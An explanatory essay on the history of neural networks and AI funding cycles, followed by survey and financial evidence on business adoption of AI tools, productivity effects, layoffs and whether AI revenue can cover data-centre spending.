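Neural networks disappeared from the courses that trained new AI researchers. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published from 1971 to 1977, whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Three had earned doctorates under Minsky. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook covered neural networks in two sentences, dismissing all attempts to train random networks as unsuccessful.

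Neural network research continued in other departments. Engineers studied pattern recognition, while psychologists and neuroscientists used networks to model memory and the growth of connections in the brain. According to Olazaran, this research was relatively stronger in Europe than in the United States. Even Lighthill had judged it more favorably than robotics.

The researchers who carried on were scattered and often didn't know each other's work. In 1979 Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson brought some of them together at a small meeting in California. Anderson thought people "were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". A field can survive without a central funder but still waste years duplicating work.

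One group that formed after the meeting helped solve the training problem. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in Nature on backpropagation. The method compares the network's answer with the correct one and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. It then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. Minsky and Papert's proofs were still correct but no longer mattered much.

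Hinton soon left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small programme he led, which included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Both had earlier worked at Bell Labs on a system for reading handwritten digits, which went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and investors rushed into the field.

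### New names for old work

After the expert systems bust, some researchers renamed their projects, as Drew McDermott had imagined. Rule-based programs sold as "business logic" because companies still wanted to automate their procedures, whatever they thought of AI. Similar programs became central to network security. A new name would have done much less for a laboratory whose main appeal was the promise of a thinking machine.

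Neural network researchers mostly called their work machine learning or pattern recognition. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whom Haigh cites in Communications of the ACM, argues that the pattern recognition community had always been largely separate from AI. Many of its members had never belonged to AI, so using another name wasn't always an attempt to escape a bad reputation.

Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee and found few who were interested. By then they had little reason to join. Their own conference, founded in 1987, grew much larger than the main American AI meeting during the 2010s.

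The separation left gaps in students' education. Haigh was not taught about neural networks in an ordinary AI course at Manchester, though students a year behind him were in the mid-1990s. In 1994 the head of the university's AI group told him that neural networks were the field's "most recent" success, although they were almost forty years old.

### Did the slump make AI more varied?

Haigh thinks AI became more interesting after the expert systems boom because researchers lost faith in the old methods. Two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s. By the early 2010s, AI researchers were spread across about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks.

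In some of the new work, researchers rejected the old assumptions completely. Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, whereas the earlier robot Shakey had first made a model of the room and then planned its moves. Other researchers tried genetic algorithms, which test many candidate solutions, combine parts of the best ones and repeat.

Judea Pearl replaced true-or-false statements with probabilities. A doctor's program using his networks might start with a low probability that a patient has pneumonia, raise it after the doctor enters a fever, and lower it again when a test points to flu.

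Several of the most successful approaches were under way before the slump began, which weakens the case that it produced this variety.

| Approach | Already under way | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical speech recognition at IBM | 1970s | Mainframes and a huge collection of text |
| Pearl's probabilistic networks | Mid-1980s | Mainly new mathematics |
| Reading handwritten digits at Bell Labs | Mid-1980s | Samples from the US Postal Service |
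| Backpropagation | 1986 | Fast computers and many examples |

The clearest case is IBM's speech research, where researchers gave up on writing rules of grammar and used the probability that one word would follow another. For this they needed a great deal of English text, which was hard to find in electronic form. Their best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could recognise 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence.

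IBM didn't regard its statistical work on language as AI, so a loss of faith in AI can't have started it. By about 1992 statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in most language research, as memory and processing power became much cheaper. Neural networks also needed data and computing power. The slump may have helped both approaches by weakening their competitors, but both would probably have advanced anyway as computers became cheaper.

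The slump better explains why Pearl's ideas spread so quickly among AI researchers, because those ideas depended less on computing power. Expert systems had handled uncertainty with numbers that their builders assigned more or less arbitrarily. Researchers could admit this weakness more easily once they no longer had a boom to defend.

The number of conferences is also an imperfect measure of variety, because a growing field tends to split into specialities even if everyone uses similar methods. Brooks himself complained about a "retreat into specialized subproblems".

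### What happens when agencies cut grants

The history of AI has no control group for measuring what funding cuts do to research, but economists have found one in other fields. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues studied sudden cuts in US federal funding for narrow fields of research. They took records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017 and linked the people each grant paid to patents, biomedical publications and tax records.

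Babina and colleagues looked for federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. They excluded programmes with large funding changes in the two years before, to avoid fields that were already in decline. This left 61 programmes with a cut and 210 for comparison. About 1,300 researchers had received most of their money from a programme that was later cut, and 16,700 depended on programmes that never had such a cut. The researchers compared how the two groups' work changed, allowing for differences between universities and departments.

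| Outcome | Effect of the cut |
|---|---|
| Researcher's total funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that have any | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down about 80% |
| Chance of being named on a patent | Roughly doubled |

Professors accounted for the fall in publications, and the missing papers were disproportionately basic research and work that would have been cited often. The extra patents tended to be less useful to later inventors. Aggregate funding for the typical programme recovered in less than three years, but the effects on individual researchers lasted longer.

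The increase in patents seems to come from the change of funder. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or start a company, while companies often want to own what they pay for. When a private organisation owned a patent, it had also funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

The results for startups and patents are less certain than those for publications. Babina and colleagues identified founders as people at a brand-new high-tech company, and in an average year only about 23 in 10,000 people in the study were at one, or about three in a group of 1,300. The publication figures cover only biomedicine, so they don't measure what happened to computer scientists' papers. The study is still relevant to AI, since its opening example is DARPA's decision in 2004 to cut university computer science funding from $214 million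 to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more research.

A longer cut did more lasting damage. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines the Pentagon's withdrawal from American universities. The Pentagon had been their most important funder of physical science and engineering, but its support fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Universities had fewer scientists, produced fewer PhDs and published less research. Early-career scientists with Pentagon money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave academia, and many went into industry.

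These figures make it more likely that university AI groups lost money in the 1970s, since most of their support came from the Pentagon. They don't settle the argument over a first AI winter, because they cover many subjects, and DARPA could have protected AI while other military funders withdrew.

### Trouble after a budget doubles

Research can suffer even if a budget only stops growing. Suppose an agency hires ten researchers for every extra $1 million in its yearly budget. If the budget rises from $100 million to $120 million and then to $140 million, the agency hires 200 people each year. If the budget then stays at $140 million, everyone keeps their job, but there are no new posts for the students universities started training while the budget was growing.

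In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen describe how funding for American medical research rose and then fell. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66% after allowing for the rising cost of research. Congress then almost froze the budget, and by 2007 its real value had dropped by 10.9%.

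While the NIH's budget was doubling, about a quarter of grant applications succeeded. Between 2003 and 2006 the NIH made 20% fewer new awards, and scientists applied more often because each application was less likely to succeed. By 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for every grant they got. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that this pressure may also push scientists towards safe, fashionable topics, though it doesn't measure this directly.

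The boom years were disappointing as well, since the number of American biomedical papers grew steadily but not much faster than before. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) recommends smooth growth and "bridge funding" to carry laboratories through sudden changes.

Their evidence is weaker than that of Babina and colleagues because they only compare the NIH before and after the doubling, not with a similar agency that grew steadily. Some of the problems also began before the doubling. The average age of scientists receiving their first major NIH grant was 42.9 in 2005, but it had been rising since 1970, when it was 35.2.

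AI research became more varied after its slump, which is surprising if shortages make scientists more cautious. One possible reason is that the NIH had less money but its reviewers still believed in the same kinds of research, so a fashionable proposal remained the safest choice. In AI, the fashionable approach, expert systems, had failed commercially, so proposing another one was no longer safe and the alternatives had a better chance.

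### Whether booms narrow research

More money for AI made the field less varied, at least for a time, because neural networks lost their funding while symbolic AI gained more. ARPA was raising its support for Stanford and other symbolic AI laboratories in the same years that Rosenblatt couldn't pay for a larger perceptron. These laboratories also had most of the access to powerful computers, and their graduates wrote the textbooks.

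During a boom, a funder with plenty of money can afford to back a few unlikely projects, as ONR did when it first funded Rosenblatt. But funders, and researchers who want jobs and grants, have good reason to favor the approach that is already succeeding.

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) links deep learning's present dominance to benchmarking, in which researchers test their programs on the same task and compare scores. After the Second World War, American scientists had largely set their own goals and judged their own progress, in return for producing useful technology. A benchmark lets an outsider see which program scores highest without understanding how the programs work. It also makes a new method that starts with a low score look like a failure, even if the method could eventually overtake the others.

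The history of neural networks supports both sides of this argument. The 2012 image recognition contest, a benchmark, allowed three people in Toronto to beat programs that specialists had refined for years. A committee of experts in those older programs might have taken much longer to change its mind. But Hinton had by then worked on neural networks for more than thirty years, and for most of that time he had no such victory to show a funder.

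## Are organisations giving up on AI tools?

Today's AI companies need to keep customers as well as funders. In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, found them hard to maintain and mostly stopped buying new ones. Businesses show little sign so far of doing the same with today's AI tools. More American businesses use AI than a year ago, and more pay for it, but many use it lightly and most haven't noticed much effect on their results.

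Surveys often seem to contradict each other because some measure whether organisations have tried a tool, while others measure whether they pay for it, keep it or gain from it. A law firm whose staff use a free chatbot is using AI without paying for it. Another firm may pay for licences that hardly anyone uses, and a third may save hours of work every week without earning any more.

### Trying

In the largest survey, the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Between 21 September and 4 October 2026, 24.6% said they had, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's chart of the Bureau's data. Large businesses use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six latest surveys and got 40.7% for businesses with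 at least 250 employees.

The same survey had caused some alarm a year earlier. The share of large businesses using AI slipped from 13.5% in June 2025 to 12% in August, and Notebookcheck reported talk of a possible "AI winter". The drop didn't last, though a change in the survey question makes the recovery look larger than it was. In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function, so 12% and 40.7% aren't comparable. But under the new wording, the share of large businesses using AI still rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

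The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026. Because of an executive order, it now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining that this used to be called AI. If later surveys show a drop in use, confusion over the name could be one reason.

A rising share also doesn't show how many businesses have stopped using AI. The increase of 7.3 percentage points means only that more businesses started than stopped. Managers' plans offer a partial check, because use should fall short of plans if people are becoming disillusioned. It did in late 2023, when businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14%. But at the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that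 TechInformed reported on.

Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Part of the gap comes from how surveys weight small firms. In the Census Bureau's figures, a corner shop counts as much as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the Bureau, estimates that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

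Much of this use is shallow. The same working paper found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. In Britain, 35% of businesses with ten or more employees were using AI in June 2026, almost three times the share in late 2023, but only 10% of those users said they used it extensively (Office for National Statistics). A firm that uses AI this lightly could drop it without much trouble, but it also hasn't spent enough on it to be badly disappointed.

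### Paying and keeping

Ramp, which issues company payment cards, tracks how many of its business customers pay for AI. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that 56.8% did in October 2026, up one percentage point from September. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's figure leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. Even so, the figure is more than twice the Census Bureau's figure for businesses using AI, most likely because Ramp's customers include an unusual number of startups and technology companies.

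Small businesses that bank with Chase are probably more typical. About 16% of them paid for AI with a Chase business card in July 2026, according to Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026), and most of those spent no more than $50 that month. Yet 83% of the roughly 700 small-business owners Chase surveyed that month said they used AI. The two groups differed, and the owners could count AI features in software they already had, but a gap that large suggests many small businesses use AI without buying it separately.

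Keeping an AI tool is the hardest of the four to measure. *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (JPMorganChase, 2026) found that 17.7% of the bank's small-business customers had paid for an AI service at least once by the end of 2025. That figure can't show whether anyone gave up, because it still counts a business that bought one month of a chatbot in 2023 and never paid again.

The researchers also found about 1.2 regular payers for every occasional one in 2022–2023 and nearly 1.8 in 2025, so the regular share rose from about 55% to 64%. This looks like a shift from experimenting to regular use, but the ratio would also rise if many occasional payers quit and the regular ones stayed, because businesses that have quit aren't in either group.

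The evidence from 2026 is more indirect. Revenue at the typical AI business that takes payments through Stripe rose 41% in the year to 8 November (Tedeschi, 2026, *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*). A seller can grow while losing customers, but only if it replaces them quickly or the rest spend more. The four main providers keep only 20% to 45% of their paying consumer subscribers for a year (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). There seems to be no equally good figure for organisations.

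### Gaining

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. If the nine in ten include the 31% of firms that didn't use AI, up to about one in seven of the firms that did use it saw some effect. The executives who used AI themselves did so for an average of only an hour and a half a week. The three years ended in early 2026, so most of that period came before the best AI agents.

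Other studies are more encouraging, partly because researchers asked about smaller benefits. In a study for the British government, Technopolis Group found that 75% of businesses using AI reported better workforce productivity, but 77% had seen no measurable rise in revenue. Productivity can improve without raising revenue if, for example, an accountant finishes a report in half the time and spends the rest of the afternoon on email.

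Company accounts suggest modest gains from AI. According to the economic consultancy Cebr (2026), a Bank for International Settlements study of more than 12,000 European and American firms found that adopting AI raised revenue per employee by about 4%, with no short-term loss of jobs. The Census Bureau's working paper also found that firms using AI more widely performed better commercially. That could be because AI helped them, or because successful firms have more money to spend on new tools.

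### What the failure figures count

The best-known evidence of disappointment is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, a project linked to the MIT Media Lab, which reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. S&P Global Market Intelligence looked at abandoned projects rather than returns, and found in the same year that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. Gartner's figure is a forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027.

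| Figure | Basis | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52 interviews, 153 survey answers and a review of about 300 public projects | No marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit |
| 42% | A survey of about 1,000 companies | Abandoning most AI projects |
| Over 40% | A forecast by Gartner's analysts | Cancelling an agent project by the end of 2027 |

#### The 95%

The 95% applies to AI tools built or adapted for a particular task. Challapally and colleagues found that 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one to successful use. The other 95% includes many organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. That is still a poor rate, but it matters much more than the 5% figure to a manager deciding whether to start a pilot.

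General chatbots such as ChatGPT did better. About 80% of organisations had tried or considered them, and about 40% had deployed them. Challapally and colleagues also found employees using their own chatbot accounts at many companies that had never bought a subscription. Some of the gains may therefore have come from tools that management didn't know about.

The sample was small and not random, and many survey answers came from people at industry conferences. Challapally and colleagues relied on users' and executives' own accounts of results, often only about six months after a pilot. They blamed most failures on tools that didn't learn from feedback or fit into people's work, and they recommended agents with memory. NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it had an interest in recommending them.

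#### Abandoned projects

A company can abandon most of its AI projects and still be happy with AI. Suppose one company tries ten cheap pilots and keeps the best four, while another tries one and keeps it. The first has abandoned most of its projects but has three more working systems than the second. The jump from 17% to 42% is hard to interpret without knowing how many projects companies had started. It would be much stronger evidence that organisations are giving up on AI if companies were dropping systems that people had come to rely on, as some did with expert systems.

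#### Gartner's agents

Gartner wrote in October 2026 that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents "today", though more than 60% expected to within two years. The 17% comes from Gartner's 2026 survey of technology executives, according to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, but Gartner carried out that survey more than a year earlier, in May and June 2025. In the same two months, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 other technology managers and found that 75% were piloting, deploying or already using agents. This figure is higher partly because it includes pilots, and probably also because people differ in what they call an agent.

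Gartner (2025) first forecast the 40% cancellation rate in June 2025, citing rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls. Alongside the forecast, it published a poll of webinar attendees on how much their organisations had invested in agents. The poll had no question about cancellations, so it can't support the 40% figure.

Even if the forecast comes true, it may not mean collapse. S&P Global found that the average company in 2025 scrapped 46% of its AI trials before putting them into use, so losing 40% of agent projects would be about normal by that standard. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. Buyers might cancel many of the other companies' products without giving up on agents.

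Businesses seem to use agents less independently than the name suggests. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that AI use by Ramp's customers stays level through the working week and falls sharply at weekends. Agents that ran for days without direction would keep working through the weekend. The pattern is still consistent with programmers giving agents several hours of work and checking the results the same day.

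### Tests on real work

METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 that sceptics still cite. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is now out of date, because the tools have changed so much. METR started a second trial later in 2025 and published estimates from it in February (METR, 2026). AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18% for programmers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect or caused a small slowdown. For the first group, the likely range ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

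The second trial broke down because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that METR therefore struggled to get a fair comparison group. Some programmers left out tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the trial probably missed some of the largest gains. Others had agents working on several tasks at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took (METR). METR concluded that AI had probably made programmers faster by late 2025 but couldn't say by how much.

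The programmers' refusal is fairly good evidence that they won't give up their tools, but weaker evidence that the tools help, since programmers in the first trial liked AI even though it slowed them down.

Later estimates are higher but depend on people's own judgement or on strong assumptions. In a survey METR published in May 2026, technical workers said AI had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's figure that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no longer than it needed to be, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his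 conclusion.

### The productivity J-curve

Optimists think many firms use AI but few see results because a major new technology is of little use until firms redesign their work around it, train people and organise their data. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out this argument in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). These changes are an investment, but mostly don't appear as one in the accounts, so measured productivity dips at first and rises later, roughly like the letter J.

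Suppose a firm has 100 employees, who each make one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and rebuild the firm's procedures around AI. Afterwards they go back to their old jobs, and everyone makes 15% more.

| Year (all figures invented) | Making goods | Rebuilding procedures | Units made | Units per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
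| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 |

Statisticians see productivity fall 10% in year 1 because they count the ten employees' wages but not the new procedures those employees are creating. From year 3 they see a large rise, which somewhat overstates the firm's progress because part of it is a return on the earlier work. The firm loses 20 units over two years and more than recovers them by the end of year 4. A researcher who checked after six months, as Challapally and colleagues often did, would have called the project a failure.

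Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the idea to computers and software. They calculated that, with this hidden investment included, American productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figures by the end of 2017.

A useless technology also produces no gains at first, so researchers would need to look at which firms improve and when to tell whether the J-curve applies to AI. It would not apply if firms that had spent heavily on reorganising were still no better off than similar firms several years later. It would also not apply if firms gained just as much by handing out chatbots and changing nothing else, because reorganising would then have contributed little to the gains.

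*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues including Brynjolfsson, provides some early evidence that firms can lose productivity before they benefit from AI. American manufacturers became less productive soon after adopting it, but early adopters later grew faster. Older firms had the most trouble. However, the study mostly covered AI from before the chatbot boom, used for jobs such as inspecting parts and predicting when machines would break down.

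The J-curve is also a poor explanation for weak productivity gains at firms that have hardly reorganised. A firm that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements hasn't made the investment that causes the initial dip, so there is no reason to expect a large delayed gain. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, a forecast researchers can check in early 2029. If the gain is still close to zero by then, the argument that firms just need more time will be much less convincing.

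### Firms that cut staff and hired again

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that replaced people with AI and regretted it. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human.

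But Klarna kept using the assistant. In late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, and its total staff was still shrinking. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course more clearly in August 2025. It had cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, but the staff's union said calls were increasing and managers were having to answer the phones. The bank apologised and cancelled the cuts.

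These stories don't seem to have put other companies off. In October 2026, customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June.

Firms that cut jobs because of AI are still fairly rare. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey from around the start of 2026 in which 2.0% of businesses said AI had decreased their total employment, 2.3% said it had increased it and 95.7% reported no change. These are percentages of firms rather than jobs, so a bank that cuts thousands of people counts the same as a shop that cuts one. In Britain, just under 7% of medium-sized businesses using AI reported a smaller workforce as a result.

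Kharazian's *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (2026) reports that, among more than 21,000 American firms, those that adopted AI increased employment by 10%. Growing firms can more easily afford new tools, which may explain part of this result. The Census Bureau's working paper, however, reports that firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to have cut jobs. If the J-curve is right and the gains come from reorganising, more job losses may still be to come.

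Two useful studies of regret and rehiring came out in 2025. For one, Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 senior managers. It found that 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those thought they had made the wrong decision about some of the cuts. The 39% is far above anything in the official surveys, so the sample was probably unusual. Also, a manager who regrets a cut doesn't necessarily reverse it.

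Visier, another software company, used employment records instead of opinions. Its data covered 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, and about 5% of those who were laid off later returned to the same employer. That rate had been fairly steady since 2018, with a slight recent rise, so AI hadn't yet caused a wave of rehiring. However, Visier included layoffs for any reason and counted only people who returned to their old employer. If a company replaced an experienced agent with AI and later hired a cheaper agent for the same job, Visier's rate would miss the reversal, and the first agent would still be out of work. The 700 agents in Klarna's announcement would be especially hard to trace, because Klarna had outsourced much of its customer service to other firms.

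## Can sales of AI pay for the spending on it?

Businesses mostly seem to be keeping their AI tools, but they pay far less for them than technology companies are spending to supply them. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than $210 billion that quarter.

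That gap doesn't prove anyone will lose money, because a data centre lasts for years and can earn back its cost long after the first few months. The owner's profit depends on what customers pay over the life of the equipment, and somebody has to cover the shortfall in the meantime.

### From the customer to the chip maker

Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic to use Claude. Anthropic runs Claude on computers it rents from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and those companies buy many of their chips from Nvidia. Some of the law firm's money passes through all three businesses, so adding up their revenue would count the same dollars several times.

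Nvidia gets paid when it sells its chips, but Amazon has to earn back what it spent on them by renting them out over several years. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua. Those sales reflect what the buyers expect to earn from AI, and their actual earnings may be very different.

Investors can cover the gap between sales and spending for a long time. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

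The two developers' results have since moved apart.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Operating loss, including staff pay in shares | About $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

The OpenAI figures come from investor documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal and reported in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The Anthropic figures come from the company's amended securities filing, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The adjusted margins exclude share-based pay and, for Anthropic, the cost of matching employees' charitable donations.

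Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. Investors held notes that convert into Anthropic shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the company profitable and points out that its cash flow in the first half of the year was $3.9 billion.

OpenAI is losing less on each dollar of sales than it did in the spring, but its total loss has grown. Its forecasts have also worried investors. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its revenue at about $50 billion a year, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

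Anthropic's main risk is its commitment to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power. About half of that falls due before the end of 2030, according to Francis (2026) in *Is there an AI bubble?*, or roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue is currently running at $68 billion a year.

Anthropic has committed to spending billions of dollars on compute, but most of its customers have made no comparable commitment to Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that they pay for what they use and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract.

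### Suppliers that fund their customers

In circular financing, a supplier puts money into a customer that then buys the supplier's products. In April 2026, for example, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, according to GeekWire, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Two months earlier, Amazon had invested $50 billion in OpenAI and signed a $100 billion cloud deal with it.

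Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion and Anthropic spends all of it with Amazon, that will cover at most a quarter of Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors. For OpenAI, the equivalent share is about half. Circular deals can therefore exaggerate demand for several years, but they can't replace paying customers indefinitely.

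In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) objects that a substantial part of the money Anthropic pays Amazon and Alphabet came from those two companies, directly or indirectly, though he sees nothing wrong with investing in a promising customer. He thinks their backing had an effect beyond the money itself, because it encouraged other investors to trust Anthropic.

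Such deals are common among the largest companies. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, studied investments from 2021 to 2025 and found that 55.2% of the investment in AI firms came from other AI firms (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026, *Circular relationships among AI firms*). The investor and the recipient also had a supply relationship in 16.1% of deals between AI firms, but those deals accounted for 46.4% of the money AI firms invested in each other. If the percentages cover the same deals, roughly a quarter of all investment in AI firms was circular.

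Frost and colleagues also give ordinary business reasons for these deals. A developer needs a reliable supply of scarce chips, and a supplier may understand a customer's prospects better than an outside investor does. But the deals make it harder to tell who would bear the losses.

Nvidia would probably bear a large share of the losses if AI sales didn't cover the spending. *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that Nvidia's stakes in other companies grew from $35.1 billion to $93.9 billion in the six months to July 2026. In August Nvidia also guaranteed up to $105 billion of payments for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, where it will be the only chip supplier. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would have to, probably when its own sales were falling. Telecom equipment makers took a similar risk in the 1990s when they lent phone companies the money to buy their equipment.

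### How much revenue would be enough?

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the four big companies expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years ago. To estimate what they would need to earn from it, we can use a total of $730 billion. Alphabet recently put about 65% of its technical spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% into data centres, which it expects to last seven to 40 years. We assume the same split for all four companies and a 20-year life for the data centres.

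1. The servers cost $474.5 billion, or $79 billion for each of six years.
2. The data centres cost $255.5 billion, or about $13 billion for each of 20 years.
3. Together they cost about $92 billion a year.
4. If half of customers' payments is left for equipment after electricity, staff and other running costs, customers need to pay $184 billion a year.

A 50% margin is generous. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter, when its revenue was $11.6 billion. The cloud companies had to pay for electricity and staff out of their share. Costs would also rise if servers had shorter lives, as sceptics such as Michael Burry expect.

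| Yearly revenue needed to cover 2026's spending | Half of revenue left for equipment | A quarter left for equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Servers last six years | $184 billion | $367 billion |
| Servers last three years | $342 billion | $684 billion |

These amounts would only pay back what the companies spent. The money not yet recovered would average about half of the original $730 billion. If investors also wanted a 10% annual return on it, customers would have to pay roughly another $73 billion a year at the higher margin.

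At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic bring in $108 billion a year, well below even the lowest figure in the table. But the comparison is a bit unfair to the cloud companies. Many other businesses rent computers from them for AI, and Google and Meta use AI to sell advertising. Some of the capital spending also isn't for AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion last quarter, only $51.1 billion of it on its cloud business.

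The companies don't plan to stop after one year, either. Suppose they spend $730 billion every year, at the higher margin.

| Yearly revenue needed | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| First year | $184 billion | $342 billion |
| Third year | $551 billion | $1.03 trillion |
| Sixth year | $1.10 trillion | $1.10 trillion |

Whether servers last three years or six makes no difference to the yearly bill by the sixth year, because the companies are then paying for one year's worth of servers every year either way. How long the servers last mostly affects how soon the revenue has to arrive. Sales would need to reach about ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now, within three years if the servers last three years, or within six if they last six.

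Tenfold growth over six years means about 47% a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues each grew by about that much in a single quarter, so that pace looks achievable. Tenfold growth in three years would mean more than doubling every year. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, but from a much smaller base.

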